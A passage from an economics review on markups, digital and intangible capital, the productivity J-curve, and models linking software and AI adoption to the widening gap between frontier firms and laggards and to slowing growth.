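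With the missing observations restored, the average markup rises slowly until 2008 and then jumps, ending near the original figure. But finance and insurance account for almost all of the increase, largely because the data count interest income as sales and usually leave interest payments out of the cost of goods sold. The estimated markup of the mortgage company Fannie Mae, for example, rises from 267% in 2011 to 2,130% in 2016. Without finance and insurance, the average rises only from a little under 1.30 in the mid-1980s to roughly 1.35 in 2016.

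De Loecker and colleagues replied in October 2025 that drug companies with almost no sales had distorted the new results. According to the abstract of their reply, quoted in himaginary's *市場支配力の増加とそれがマクロ経済において持つ意味* (2025), a Japanese blog post, these companies produce implausible values of θ for a whole group of manufacturing industries, and the original findings hold under other sample restrictions. Benkard and colleagues then removed the entire drug industry and got nearly the same result as before. They argue that the reply excluded only the drug companies with low markups and kept those with very high ones.

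Their rejoinder is convincing and makes a large, economy-wide rise in markups doubtful. Two of the original findings still hold in weaker form. Sales moved towards firms with high markups, and markups at the top of the distribution rose, though by about half as much as originally found. Markups within existing firms fell on average.

### Correcting the global gap

Andrews and colleagues used the same formula to correct the gap between the global frontier and other firms. They took labour as the flexible input, estimated one θ for each industry across all countries, and subtracted the log of each firm's markup from the log of its MFP. Among firms ranked by uncorrected MFP, frontier markups rose relative to laggards' only in services. That increase accounted for about a third of the widening there before the financial crisis, but most of it reversed afterwards, so markups explain less than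 a third over the whole period.

They also ranked firms by corrected MFP, which should exclude firms that reach the frontier only by charging high prices. The table shows how much faster productivity grew at frontier firms than at laggards, in log points a year.

| | MFP | MFP corrected for markups |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Services other than data services | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Data services | 5.5 | 5.0 |

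The correction removes only about a tenth of the divergence in each case. Laggards' catch-up also slows more when Andrews and colleagues use corrected MFP.

The dispute over missing observations does not affect this result, because Andrews and colleagues used a different database and left out finance. The lack of price data also matters little, because they rely on trends and comparisons between firms, not on the level of markups. Their choice of labour as the flexible input is a bigger concern. A frontier firm that automates will have a low labour share because of its technology, but a common θ makes this look like a high markup, as it did for the well-run bakery. The correction then subtracts too much. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the exercise with materials instead of labour in 18 countries, the gap still widened.

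Another step in the calculation probably makes the correction too small. To compute the labour share, Andrews and colleagues divided each firm's wage bill by the value added predicted from its capital, labour and materials, rather than by its actual value added, because firms choose their inputs before they know about unexpected good or bad luck. But the station bakery and the ordinary bakery have identical inputs and wage bills, so the method gives them the same predicted value added and the same markup. The whole effect of the station's higher price therefore remains in its corrected productivity. De Ridder and colleagues discuss a related weakness of the standard procedure, which assumes that productivity is the only unobserved factor affecting demand for a firm's products.

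The 2013 averages suggest that this matters in practice. Frontier manufacturers had about 3.7 times the value added per worker of laggards but paid wages only about 60% higher, so their labour share must have been less than half as large. With actual value added, the formula would give them markups more than twice as high as the laggards', whereas in the published estimates their markups are only about 5% higher.

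Using actual value added would cause the opposite error. The station bakery and the well-run bakery both pay 50% of their value added in wages, so the formula would give them the same markup, and the correction would remove the well-run bakery's real advantage along with the station bakery's high price. The estimate of "less than a third" could therefore be too high or too low.

### Evidence from prices and quantities

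Data on prices and quantities are the best check on markups estimated from revenue, because they show how much each firm produces. De Ridder and colleagues had such data for French manufacturers and estimated each firm's markup twice, once from quantities and once from revenue. Within industries, the two estimates had a correlation of 0.63, and their changes over time had a correlation of 0.80. Revenue data gave the wrong average markup for French manufacturing but roughly the right trend.

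This supports using accounts to study changes in the gap, although both estimates use the same formula and would share any error in its assumptions about technology. The French data also cover only manufacturing, while Andrews and colleagues found that markups contributed to the gap only in services. The evidence is weakest in the sectors where the gap widened most, because the output of a consultancy or a web portal is hard to count.

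Studies of single industries usually have detailed data on prices and quantities. In *Industrial Organization and The Rise of Market Power*, Miller (2024) reviewed those that follow an industry over a long period. He concluded that technological change mattered a great deal, and that the studies do not point to weak antitrust enforcement as a cause of greater market power. However, these studies examine whole industries and do not measure the gap between frontier firms and laggards.

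### How much of the gap is technological

In manufacturing, the productivity gap probably widened mostly for technological reasons. Andrews and colleagues found that frontier firms' markups there did not rise relative to other firms', and American plant records show little or no long-run increase in average markups when θ varies between detailed industries. Price evidence from American industries that became more concentrated after 2002 is a reason not to rule out market power, but it concerns large firms in one country.

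In services, the estimates imply that at least two thirds of the divergence was not due to markups. Two thirds is a reasonable central guess, but without data on prices and quantities nobody can tell whether the true share is closer to half or to all.

Andrews and colleagues use "technological" broadly, to include management and the ability to combine software, data and skills. Some of the remaining gap may also be a return on intangible capital that balance sheets omit.

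## Digital capital: how it is measured and who holds it

The clearest example of the intangible capital that balance sheets omit is the work that makes software useful. An enterprise system runs a company's orders, stock and accounts from a single database. Rock (2021), in *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms*, describes a firm that pays $10 million for the hardware and software of such a system and another $100 million to redesign the business around it. For computer projects in general, Rock cites a 2008 estimate that IT capital makes up 10% of the cost, complementary technology 15%, and organisational work such as training and new procedures 75%.

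National estimates also show that this kind of work is a large investment. According to *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework*, organisational capital was the largest category of intangible investment in 2023 across 22 EU countries and seven others, ahead of research and development (R&D) and software.

### Counting the people who build it

Rock was presenting joint work with Prasanna Tambe, Lorin Hitt and Erik Brynjolfsson. In a paper of the same title, Tambe, Hitt and colleagues (2020) estimated how much digital capital individual American companies own. Their definition excludes anything that appears on the balance sheet. Brands and patents count only to the extent that they go together with IT spending, and general education does not count because the firm doesn't own it.

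Firms do not sell digital capital separately, so it has no market price. The researchers inferred it from the number of IT workers at each firm and the firm's stock market value.

LinkedIn gave them access to employment histories from its database of more than 180 million profiles. They sorted job titles into 136 groups and counted the IT occupations, such as software engineers, data analysts and system administrators. Because LinkedIn use varies by occupation and by firm, they adjusted the counts, using official statistics for the total number of workers in each occupation. Suppose that profiles cover 80% of all software engineers, and 60% of one firm's staff against 50% at the average firm. The estimated coverage of that firm's engineers is 0.8 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 96%, so 480 profiles would imply 500 engineers.

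In 2005, the average firm in the main sample had about 3,200 IT workers, or 5% of its workforce, compared with just over 2% in the country as a whole.

### From market value to a stock of capital

Tambe and colleagues then estimated how much market value goes with each kind of asset:

V(i,t) = β₁ × PPE(i,t) + β₂ × OA(i,t) + β₃ × IT(i,t) + controls + ε(i,t)

V is the market value of firm i in year t, PPE is its property, plant and equipment, OA is its other recorded assets, and IT is its IT workforce, valued at $100,000 per worker. Across about 84,000 yearly observations from 1987 to 2016, a dollar of physical capital was associated with about $1.50 of market value and a dollar of other assets with $1.00. A dollar of yearly spending on IT staff was associated with $14 of market value, or $9 when the researchers compared each firm only with itself over time. Shareholders do not own the staff,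 so most of that value should come from what the staff have built up over the years.

To track the value of digital capital over time, they repeated the regression for each year, including data from the years on either side, and multiplied that year's β₃ by each firm's IT workforce. Two firms with equally large IT workforces in the same year therefore get the same value, even if one uses its workforce far better.

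A higher value can mean that firms own more digital capital or that investors are paying more for each unit of it, and only the first adds to what firms can produce. To separate the two, Tambe and colleagues used a method that Robert Hall published in 2001. It has two equations:

V(t) = q(t) × K(t)

q(t) = 1 + α × [K(t) − K(t−1)] / K(t−1)

V is now the value of a firm's digital capital alone, K is the quantity and q is the price of one installed unit. A unit costs 1 to buy, but installing it disrupts the business, and the constant α measures how much worse the disruption gets when a firm installs a lot at once. A firm that invests sensibly adds units until the cost of the last one, including the disruption, equals what investors think it is worth once installed. Rapid growth in the quantity therefore goes with a high price. If we know last year's quantity and this year's value, we can solve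 for this year's quantity and price.

Take a firm that starts with 100 units at a price of 1, and set α to 3, the paper's baseline. In the first year, the value of its digital capital jumps from 100 to 192. The new quantity must satisfy

K × [1 + 3 × (K − 100) / 100] = 192

The solution is K = 120, because 20% growth gives a price of 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6, and 1.6 × 120 = 192. In the second year the value falls to 171.6, so

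K × [1 + 3 × (K − 120) / 120] = 171.6

and K = 132, with 10% growth and a price of 1.3.

| Year | Value | Quantity | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 192 | 120 | 1.6 |
| 2 | 171.6 | 132 | 1.3 |

The value nearly doubles in the first year, while the stock grows by only a fifth. In the second year the value falls by 11%, but the stock still grows.

The estimate depends on α and on the starting quantity, neither of which anyone can observe. If α were 1.5 or 6 instead of 3, the quantity in the first year would be 131 or 112 instead of 120. An error in the starting quantity fades with time. If the firm began with 100 units but the researcher assumed 50, the estimate would be 50% too low at the start but 27% too low by the second year, at 96 instead of 132. Tambe and colleagues tried several values of both and found that this changed the level of the series but not its path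 over thirty years.

### Who has it

The main results come from 277 companies that stayed listed from 1987 to 2016. Their digital capital was worth about $5 billion per firm at the peak of the dot-com boom and about half that in the years after the crash. Much of this swing came from the price of digital capital, which peaked around 2000 and otherwise stayed close to 1. The quantity grew fastest during the boom, fell for a few years after the crash and then recovered. The value rose again after 2010 while the price was stable, so the researchers attribute that rise to a larger quantity.

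By 2016, the stock of digital capital equalled about 25% of these firms' physical capital. The paper's abstract instead gives at least 25% of firms' assets, which would be a much larger amount. In 2005, the average firm in the sample had $6.2 billion of physical capital and $14.9 billion of other recorded assets. In those proportions, a quarter of physical capital is only about 7% of recorded assets. The calculations in the body of the paper support the smaller figure.

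The 10% of firms with the highest market values, which Tambe and colleagues call superstars, hold most digital capital. *Digital Capital and Superstar Firms* (2021), Luohan Academy's summary of a webinar with Brynjolfsson, reports that they hold about 2.5 times as much as the next 10%. The bottom half of the sample accumulated almost none. Other assets also became more concentrated, but roughly in step with employment. Digital capital per worker rose much faster at the top firms than elsewhere, at least until 2008, after which the concentration of digital capital levelled off.

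Google, Facebook and Amazon are not among the 277 companies, because none was listed in 1987. In a broader sample of about 5,200 firms that includes newer ones, the top tenth has an even wider lead.

Almost all of the increase in concentration came from one group of industries covering information, finance, property and professional services. The researchers found no significant change in manufacturing, in trade and transport, or in construction and utilities. In the Orbis data, however, the productivity gap widened in manufacturing too. Growing concentration of digital capital could therefore help explain the gap in services, but it explains the gap among manufacturers poorly.

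### How much productivity it accounts for

Tambe and colleagues added their estimates to a standard production function, which relates each firm's value added to its labour and capital. In data ending around 2000, 1% more digital capital was associated with 0.034% more value added, about the same as for recorded IT capital. For 1997–2000 alone the figure was 0.093%, with a wide margin of error. When they also accounted for R&D, the 0.034% estimate fell to 0.022% and was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

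These effects are small compared with the productivity gap. If one firm has ten times as much digital capital per worker as another, the estimate of 0.034 implies that its labour productivity is about 8% higher, and the estimate of 0.093 implies about 24%. In Orbis, the average frontier manufacturer produces 3.7 times as much per worker as a laggard. Errors in measuring digital capital probably push the estimates down, and the stock has grown a good deal since 2000, so the true contribution today could be larger, but it would have to be several times larger to account for most of the gap.

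The abstract also reports that digital capital predicts productivity about three years ahead, but the evidence for that delay is mixed. One test relates productivity to digital capital in the same year, and then to digital capital one, two and three years earlier. The coefficient is largest for the same year, at 0.019, and falls to 0.013, 0.010 and 0.010 for the earlier years. The other test compares changes over longer and longer periods, and its coefficient grows from 0.005 over one year to 0.013 over three and 0.026 over ten. That is what one would expect if digital capital takes time to become useful. But measurement errors distort short-term changes more than long-term ones, so they would produce the same pattern even with no delay.

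These findings do not prove that digital capital causes high productivity. Comparing each firm with itself over time removes permanent differences, such as a good location, but it does not rule out that a firm hires programmers because business is going well.

### What else a share price contains

Hall's method assumes competitive markets, which is a problem in a study of superstar firms. Suppose the station bakery and the ordinary bakery on the street had shareholders. After paying for ingredients and wages, the station bakery keeps €1,500 a day and the ordinary one €500, although their ovens and staff are the same. Investors would pay about three times as much for the station bakery. An economist who assumed competitive markets would conclude that it owned a large stock of invisible capital, but it earns more because its location lets it charge €4 for a loaf.

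The estimates include only the part of market value that is correlated with IT staff, so captive customers distort them only if firms with captive customers also employ more IT staff. That is plausible for online platforms, where the same software serves customers and makes it hard for them to leave.

Hall's equations separate sudden changes in a firm's value from gradual ones, whatever their cause. If growing market power raised a firm's value by 7% a year for a decade, the equations would eventually give a stock that grows by 7% a year at a constant price of 1.21. The stable price after 2010 therefore does not show that firms really added capacity, as Tambe and colleagues argue it does. The link with productivity does not show this either, because value added also rises when a firm charges more.

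According to Luohan Academy, Neil Thompson asked in the webinar why share prices should reflect the value of digital capital and not just supply and demand for shares, and Shang-Jin Wei asked how globalisation and changes in market structure affect the measurement. Separating price from quantity partly answers Thompson, because it removes much of the dot-com bubble from the estimated stock of digital capital. Wei's question is harder to answer because those changes were slow.

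The companies in the sample are also unusually large, with an average market value of $35 billion and 57,000 employees in 2005. The average frontier manufacturer in Orbis has 45 employees and most likely no share price, so we cannot tell from these estimates whether digital capital explains its productivity lead.

The employment records are weaker for earlier years. LinkedIn did not exist in the 1990s, so the early figures depend on people who later filled in their careers and on a second collection of online résumés. Coverage improved every year and was nearly complete for software engineers by the end of the period. The researchers correct for average coverage by firm, occupation and year, but it is difficult to remove the bias from contractors who list the client as their employer, which they often do, especially when the client is more prestigious than the company that pays them. This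 would inflate the measured size of famous firms' IT departments and exaggerate the concentration of digital capital. Outsourcing would understate that concentration if the most valuable firms buy more of their IT from outside, because those workers may not appear in the firms' counts. In the version published by the Brookings Institution, Tambe and Hitt (2021) disclose that LinkedIn could review the paper for confidential information but had no other editorial control.

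### The productivity J-curve

Unrecorded investment also distorts productivity statistics, and the distortion changes direction over time. While a firm is reorganising itself around a new technology, it pays people whose work does not count as output, so it looks less productive than it is. Later the reorganisation pays off, and the firm looks more productive than it is, because the statistics record the extra output but not the capital behind it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named the effect after the shape of the resulting graph, which dips and then rises. In simplified form,

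measured MFP growth − true MFP growth ≈ a × g(K) − b × g(I)

where g(K) is the growth of the hidden capital stock, g(I) is the growth of hidden investment, a is the share of income that the hidden capital earns, and b is hidden investment as a share of output. At first investment rises quickly and the stock is still too small to earn much, so the difference is negative. Once investment levels off and the stock is large, it becomes positive.

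The J-curve can also create or exaggerate a productivity gap between firms. Suppose two identical firms each produce 100 a year. One spends the first two years reorganising, which takes a tenth of its staff away from ordinary work, and then produces 115 a year. The other does the same three years later.

| Year | Early investor | Late investor | Measured lead of early investor | Lead if hidden investment counts as output |
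|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 1–2 | 90 | 100 | −10% | 0% |
| 3 | 115 | 100 | 15% | 15% |
| 4–5 | 115 | 90 | 28% | 15% |
| 6 | 115 | 115 | 0% | 0% |

In years 4 and 5 the measured gap is almost twice the real one, and the two firms' combined output falls from 215 to 205. An economist whose data end in year 5 would see a widening gap and falling productivity, although the late investor is about to catch up.

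The evidence on laggards does not fit this hopeful account of the productivity gap well. Laggards in the dip of their own J-curves would be accumulating digital capital, but the less valuable half of firms in the listed sample accumulated almost none. In Orbis, the gap widened for twelve years, far longer than the delay that Tambe and colleagues estimate, and the rate of catch-up fell. The J-curve probably exaggerates the gap at times, but it is unlikely to have caused most of it.

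Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that counting the intangible capital that goes with computer hardware and software would put the level of economy-wide American MFP 15.9% above the official figure at the end of 2017. This doesn't mean the slowdown was an illusion, because firms were also making uncounted investments in the fast-growing 1990s. Only the part of the 15.9% that built up after the mid-2000s could offset the slowdown.

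In June 2021, Brynjolfsson predicted that productivity growth in developed countries would rise in the coming years as firms benefited from earlier investment. Growth did rise in the United States, but in the median OECD country it was no faster in 2020–24 than before.

One reason may be that other countries invested less. Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues (2026) applied the method to France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States. A VoxEU column with related results for five developed countries reports that software investment may have caused a large understatement of American productivity growth. It found no J-curve from software in France and Japan, and attributes this to less active digitalisation. The productivity gap between the United States and the other countries would then be wider than official figures show. Correcting for this would also widen the global gap between frontier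 firms and laggards, since part of that gap is between countries.

These studies rely on the stock market, but a J-curve also appears in other data. In *Unveiling the J-curve*, Bijnens, Konings and Putseys used records of transactions between Belgian businesses to measure spending on software, R&D, design, training and organisational capital. They found a J-curve at the firm level, and returns on intangibles well above those on traditional inputs. Such high returns should attract more investment, so something must be stopping many firms from investing, perhaps a shortage of finance or of the right skills.

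The fall in productivity after firms adopt AI is sometimes a real loss rather than a measurement error. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, used Census Bureau data for 2017 and 2021 and found that manufacturers became less productive at first when they deployed AI. Half-finished goods piled up, and firms bought more robots and cut staff. Better accounting would not remove these adjustment costs. Early adopters that survived the initial losses later grew faster on average, but a firm with thin profits has good reason not to take the risk.

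### Software that competitors cannot buy

Industry data provide a check on the link between digital capital and superstar firms without relying on share prices or LinkedIn. In *Intangibles and Industry Concentration*, Matej Bajgar, Chiara Criscuolo and Jonathan Timmis (2021) studied the United States, Japan and 11 European countries between 2002 and 2014. The largest firms' share of sales rose in most countries and sectors, and it rose more where firms invested more in intangibles, especially innovation, software and data. This relationship was stronger in digital-intensive and more globalised industries. However, earlier OECD work found that concentration did not rise mainly in digital-intensive sectors, so intangibles seem to matter well beyond the technology industry.

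James Bessen (2020), in *Industry Concentration and Information Technology*, studied one type of intangible, software that companies develop for their own use. American firms were spending about $250 billion a year on it. Bessen found a strong link between this proprietary software and rising concentration, enough to account for most of the increase, with the four largest firms in each industry benefiting most. Because large firms may simply write more software, Bessen used an instrumental variable. Instruments are hard to find for whole industries, so the direction of the result is more secure than the claim that software explains most of the rise.

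Proprietary software is a barrier to diffusion because nobody sells it. Every firm in an industry can order a new machine from an equipment maker, but when a retailer writes its own system for predicting demand, its rivals must hire programmers, collect data and reorganise to match it. Large rivals can spread that cost over more sales. Rivals that know how the system works still have to build their own, and Tambe and colleagues compare such knowledge to having the blueprints of a competitor's plant without the plant itself.

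This fits the OECD's finding that laggards catch up more slowly in digital-intensive industries. Customers still benefit when the software lowers the leaders' costs, as long as competition makes the leaders pass on the savings.

### Capital that goes with AI

There is still no good estimate of how much intangible capital firms have built around AI. The Bureau of Labor Statistics captures AI only implicitly, as part of the software that firms use in production (Maharaj, Forshay and Janocha Redmond, 2026, *AI and the rise of software investment*). *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) estimates that software products and software R&D contributed half of the 2% average yearly growth in American labour productivity between 2017 and 2024. *Rewiring Europe's Productivity Framework* reports from the same research that software-producing industries,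 a small part of the economy, accounted for about 40% of the acceleration in MFP growth.

Market values are a poor guide to the quantity of AI-related capital. *IT, AI and the Growth of Intangible Capital* (Tambe, Hitt and colleagues, 2019) found that AI was associated with high market values before it was associated with higher revenue or productivity. Rock described AI-related digital capital in 2021 as having high prices and low quantities, as Hall's equations imply for any new asset. If a firm's small stock of such capital doubles in a year and α is 3, its price is 1 + 3 × 1 = 4, so three quarters of its value reflects the cost of growing quickly.

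Early evidence suggested that AI use would grow more in firms that already had more digital capital. Rock found that these firms later employed more people with AI skills, after controlling for size, year and industry. The association was modest. Firms with twice the digital capital had about 5% more AI skills a year later and 7% more after four years. These figures predate the spread of generative AI.

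More recent work finds less advantage for firms that started ahead. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, measured AI investment by the number of employees with AI skills, and found that it was associated with productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. They attribute the gains to organisation capital, the lasting knowledge a firm acquires by doing its work, and find them only for AI jobs that help to build it. According to Babina, in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact*, the effect was about one percentage point of extra growth a year between 2018 and 2024 for each additional standard deviation of AI investment. The gains were especially strong at firms that began with less organisation capital. If that holds up, AI could help some firms catch up, but only those that hire AI specialists.

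Baslandze, McClure and colleagues find that the typical firm that adopts AI adds little capital per worker, which suggests that it is mostly renting intangible capital from its suppliers, a cheaper option than building its own. Laggards did not catch up faster in industries that bought more IT services, which is a reason to doubt that rented AI will close the gap by itself. Digital capital wears out about as fast as R&D, by Tambe and colleagues' 2019 estimates. The spread of AI appears to be speeding this up, so a leading firm that stops investing may lose its advantage sooner than it would have twenty years ago.

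## Models of why leaders pull away while growth slows

Better software could explain why some firms pulled ahead, but not why growth slowed. If anything, leaders with lower costs should have raised overall productivity growth. Economists have therefore built models in which a single change produces both results. They choose a model's parameters to match real data (calibration), then change one parameter and see what follows. This can show that a cause could have produced the trends, and roughly how large its effect could have been, but not that it did produce them, since another cause might fit the data equally well.

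### Slower copying

Akcigit and Ates (2020), in *What Happened to U.S. Business Dynamism?*, study industries in which a leader and a follower compete by innovating. Each year the follower also has some chance of catching up simply by learning what the leader knows, which reduces the leader's profit.

A fall in the chance that a follower catches up with the leader has two effects, which Akcigit and Ates call the composition effect and the incentive effect. Suppose that each year one firm takes the lead in 20% of the industries where the firms are level, and the follower catches up in 20% of the rest. In the long run, half of all industries are level. If level industries grow by 3% a year, because competition pushes both firms to innovate, and the others grow by 1%, the economy grows by 2%.

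If the catch-up rate halves to 10%, only a third of industries are level and growth falls to 1.7%. This fall is the composition effect. But a lead that lasts longer is worth more, so level firms try harder to win one. If growth in level industries rises to 3.5% and 25% of them acquire a leader each year, total growth is still only 1.7%, because firms win their leads sooner and then keep them, leaving 29% of industries level.

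Akcigit and Ates fitted a model of this kind to the American economy to compare possible causes of the trends. According to the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the causes they compared were corporate taxes, research subsidies, the cost of entering a market and the diffusion of knowledge. Weaker diffusion had by far the largest role. *Trends in U.S. Business Dynamism and the Innovation Landscape* (2023) restates that weaker diffusion can account for most of the trends associated with weaker business dynamism. As supporting evidence, Akcigit and Ates show that patenting has become more concentrated among the firms that already hold the most patents.

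The fall in measured catch-up among European and other laggards is also consistent with slower diffusion. But the chance of catching up is an input to the model, so the model shows what slower diffusion would do but can't explain why diffusion slowed. The four candidate explanations also did not include technology itself. If software made the leaders' methods harder to copy, that would appear in the model as weaker diffusion.

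### Efficient firms in every market

In *A Theory of Falling Growth and Rising Rents*, Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2022) also try to explain the boom that came before the slowdown. In American manufacturing, trade and services, productivity grew by 0.8% a year in 1988–95, 2.1% in 1996–2005 and 0.4% in 2006–19.

In this model, firms differ in the quality of their products and the efficiency of their processes. Any rival can improve on a product's quality, but rivals cannot copy the efficiency of a firm's processes, such as Walmart's logistics, which applies to everything the firm sells. Overhead stops the most efficient firms from taking over the economy because it rises with the square of the number of product lines, so a firm with twice as many lines pays four times as much overhead.

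If this overhead falls, as it might when computers make a sprawling company easier to run, efficient firms expand into more product lines. Productivity jumps because their better processes now cover more of the economy. Afterwards, however, anyone who invents a better product is more likely to compete with an efficient firm selling the old one.

For example, suppose each new version of a product is 30% better than the last, and efficient firms produce 20% more per worker than ordinary ones. Competition from the seller of the old version limits what the innovator can charge. An ordinary innovator can set a markup of 1.3 against an ordinary rival, but only 1.3 / 1.2 = 1.08 against an efficient one. An efficient innovator can set a markup of 1.3 × 1.2 = 1.56 against an ordinary rival and 1.3 against an efficient one. The table uses the model's equations to show what happens as efficient firms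 spread. Margins are before overhead and research costs.

| Efficient firms' share of product lines | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Average margin on a line, ordinary firm | 15% | 11% |
| Average margin on a line, efficient firm | 29% | 26% |
| Labour share, ordinary firm | 85% | 89% |
| Labour share, efficient firm | 71% | 74% |
| Labour share, whole economy | 77.6% | 77.3% |

In the model, an ordinary firm's reward for innovating falls by about 30%, so it does less research and growth slows. The labour share rises within both kinds of firm, but business shifts to the kind with the lower share. Autor and colleagues found much the same combination in most American sectors. In this simple version of the model, the two effects nearly cancel, so it explains the pattern better than it explains the large fall in manufacturing's labour share.

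Aghion and colleagues fitted the model to 1987–95, then changed overhead and the cost of research to reproduce the concentration and growth recorded after 2005. The slowdown was one of the targets, so the interesting result is its split between the two causes. Cheaper overhead explains 0.25 points of the 0.42-point fall in growth between the first and last periods, and costlier research explains the rest. Cheaper overhead explains a much smaller share of the boom, only 0.31 of 1.31 points.

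They also tried a version in which efficient firms became even more efficient. This change alone cut long-run growth by 0.63 percentage points, more than the actual fall, and lowered welfare by the equivalent of 3.3% of consumption. Improvements at the best firms can thus leave people worse off, because those firms do not account for how their expansion discourages other innovators.

### A fixed outlay that lowers unit cost

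*Market Power and Innovation in the Intangible Economy* (De Ridder 2024) starts from the fact that software is expensive to write but costs almost nothing to use for one more unit of output. A firm that adopts it therefore takes on higher fixed costs in exchange for lower unit costs.

Suppose a bakery makes 300,000 loaves a year at a cost of €2.50 each. Software that plans baking and deliveries would cut the cost to €2.00 a loaf, but would itself cost €2 million a year to build and maintain.

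| Loaves per year | Cost per loaf without system | Cost per loaf with system | Yearly gain from system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 (one bakery) | €2.50 | €8.67 | −€1.85 million |
| 4 million | €2.50 | €2.50 | 0 |
| 6 million (chain of 20) | €2.50 | €2.33 | +€1 million |

The system pays only above 4 million loaves. Scale is not the only thing that matters, because some firms are better at using software than others. A second chain of 20 bakeries that needed €3.5 million to get the same saving would do better without it. De Ridder writes the yearly outlay as

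outlay = w × φ × (1/s² − 1)

where w is the wage, s is the fraction of the original unit cost that remains, and φ is low for firms that use software well. Cutting unit cost by 40% takes about three times the outlay of cutting it by 20%.

Suppose the second chain invents a loaf that customers value 5% more. The chain cannot charge less than €2.50, which to customers is like paying €2.38 for the old one. The first chain can go down to €2.33, so it keeps the market and nobody bakes the better loaf. The improvement would have to be worth more than about 7% to win the market. In De Ridder's calibration to the United States, the average innovation is worth 6%.

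Growth falls both because innovations are blocked and because research becomes concentrated in fewer firms. Software-rich firms earn more from each product and are harder to displace, so they do more research, but each firm's research has diminishing returns. In the calibration, a firm must spend four times as much to innovate twice as often. If two firms that each spend €50 million on research shift to €120 million and €10 million, total spending rises by 30% but the number of innovations stays the same. De Ridder uses this to explain why American companies' research spending rose by about 65% relative to GDP over 30 years while productivity growth fell.

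De Ridder fitted the model to American listed companies and to French tax records on about a million firms. Fixed costs rose from 13% to 23% of total costs in the United States between 1979 and 2015, and from 9.5% to 14% in France between 1994 and 2016. To reproduce this rise and the fall in the number of start-ups, De Ridder assumed that a few new firms are better at using software. In the American case, 7.9% of entrants can achieve the same saving for 26% less.

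| Change between the old and new long run | US, model | US, data | France, model | France, data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity growth, percentage points | −0.3 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −1.3 |
| Average markup, points | +14.6 | +27 | +5.6 | +11 |
| Research spending relative to value added | +35% | +65% | +20% | +6% |

The model's parameters were not chosen to match any of these rows, which makes the fit more impressive than if they had been. The model explains a third of the American slowdown and very little of the French one. In the model, American growth rises from 1.3% a year to a peak of 1.6% after eight years, then settles at about 1.0%.

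The American estimate is vulnerable because it relies on margins from De Loecker and colleagues. De Ridder measures fixed costs by subtracting profit from the margin over unit cost. If markups outside finance rose as little as Benkard and colleagues' corrected figures suggest, fixed costs also rose less, and software would explain less of the slowdown. However, De Ridder reports that other markup estimates give a similar trend in fixed costs. The mechanism also works without rising markups. When De Ridder holds markups constant, American growth falls by 0.5 points instead of 0.3, because leaders lose the added incentive to innovate that higher markups provide.

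The most important result for AI is that the same technology raises or lowers long-run growth depending on how many firms can use it well. Welfare falls by about 9% when 7.9% of American entrants are good at using software, but rises by 2% when 25% are and by 20% when 50% are.

### Cheap money

Liu, Mian and Sufi (2022) attribute the trends to the long fall in interest rates. As De Ridder summarises their argument, low rates raise investment most at the market leader, which discourages followers from doing research. The leader then faces less competition from them and cuts its own research too.

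Interest rates matter because they determine what a lead's future profits are worth today. A lead that brings in €10 million a year for ever is worth €200 million at an interest rate of 5% and €1 billion at 1%, so the leader will spend far more to protect it at the lower rate. The follower also stands to gain more from taking the lead, but it must first catch up and then overtake a rival that is prepared to outspend it. In this model, a fall in rates briefly raises growth, but within a quarter growth is below its starting point.

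### Which facts separate the models

All of these models can produce a widening gap between leaders and followers, rising concentration and slower growth, but several other facts help to distinguish between them.

The boom of 1996–2005 supports the models of Aghion and colleagues and of De Ridder, which produce years of faster growth before the slowdown. Slower copying by itself does not explain the boom. The Orbis data also fit these models, since productivity growth at the frontier dropped sharply after 2007.

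Research spending has been high even as growth slowed, which favors De Ridder's model. De Ridder notes that research declines along with growth in the model of Aghion and colleagues. It also declines in Liu, Mian and Sufi's model. Aghion and colleagues' model can reproduce the high spending only if research also becomes more expensive.

Evidence on markups within firms favours the model of Aghion and colleagues, in which the typical firm's markup falls while the average rises. The typical firm's markup stays the same in De Ridder's model and rises in most others. Benkard and colleagues' corrected estimates and census payroll figures outside manufacturing both point to a fall.

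The falling number of start-ups fits De Ridder's model, but Aghion and colleagues' model can't address it because it assumes a fixed number of firms. Slower catch-up in digital industries fits De Ridder's model or Akcigit and Ates's much better than it fits an explanation based on falling interest rates, because rates fell for every industry at once. Unlike the other explanations, the interest-rate explanation can be tested against the sharp rise in rates in 2022 and 2023. If low rates were the main cause, followers should since have begun to recover.

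The models are partly compatible, and none is best on every count. Weaker diffusion is the broadest description, and costly proprietary software is the best available explanation for why diffusion might have weakened.

### AI with a fixed cost of adoption

Firooz, Leduc and Liu (2026) apply some of the same ideas to AI in *Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* and conclude that it does both, one after the other.

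In the model, firms differ in productivity, and the more productive ones are larger and charge higher markups. A firm can produce with ordinary labour alone or pay a fixed cost to adopt AI. AI replaces some ordinary workers but needs staff with AI skills to run it, and only firms above a certain productivity find it worthwhile. Separate companies make the AI from data and energy. The data are a by-product of all firms' output, the supply of energy is fixed, and new AI producers can enter the market.

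When AI gets cheaper, firms that already use it use more of it, cut their costs and gain customers. These firms are large, so concentration rises. But cheaper AI also leads smaller firms to adopt it, and they win customers back. At first few firms do this, so the expansion of existing users has the larger effect. As adoption spreads, the effect of the new users grows, and the share of sales held by the top 10% of firms starts to fall once about 15% of firms use AI. A fall in the fixed cost of adoption also makes this share rise and then fall.

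How the average markup changes depends on why AI spreads. If AI itself gets cheaper, its users' costs fall and the average markup keeps rising. If adoption gets easier instead, the average markup rises and then falls, because the later adopters are smaller firms with lower markups.

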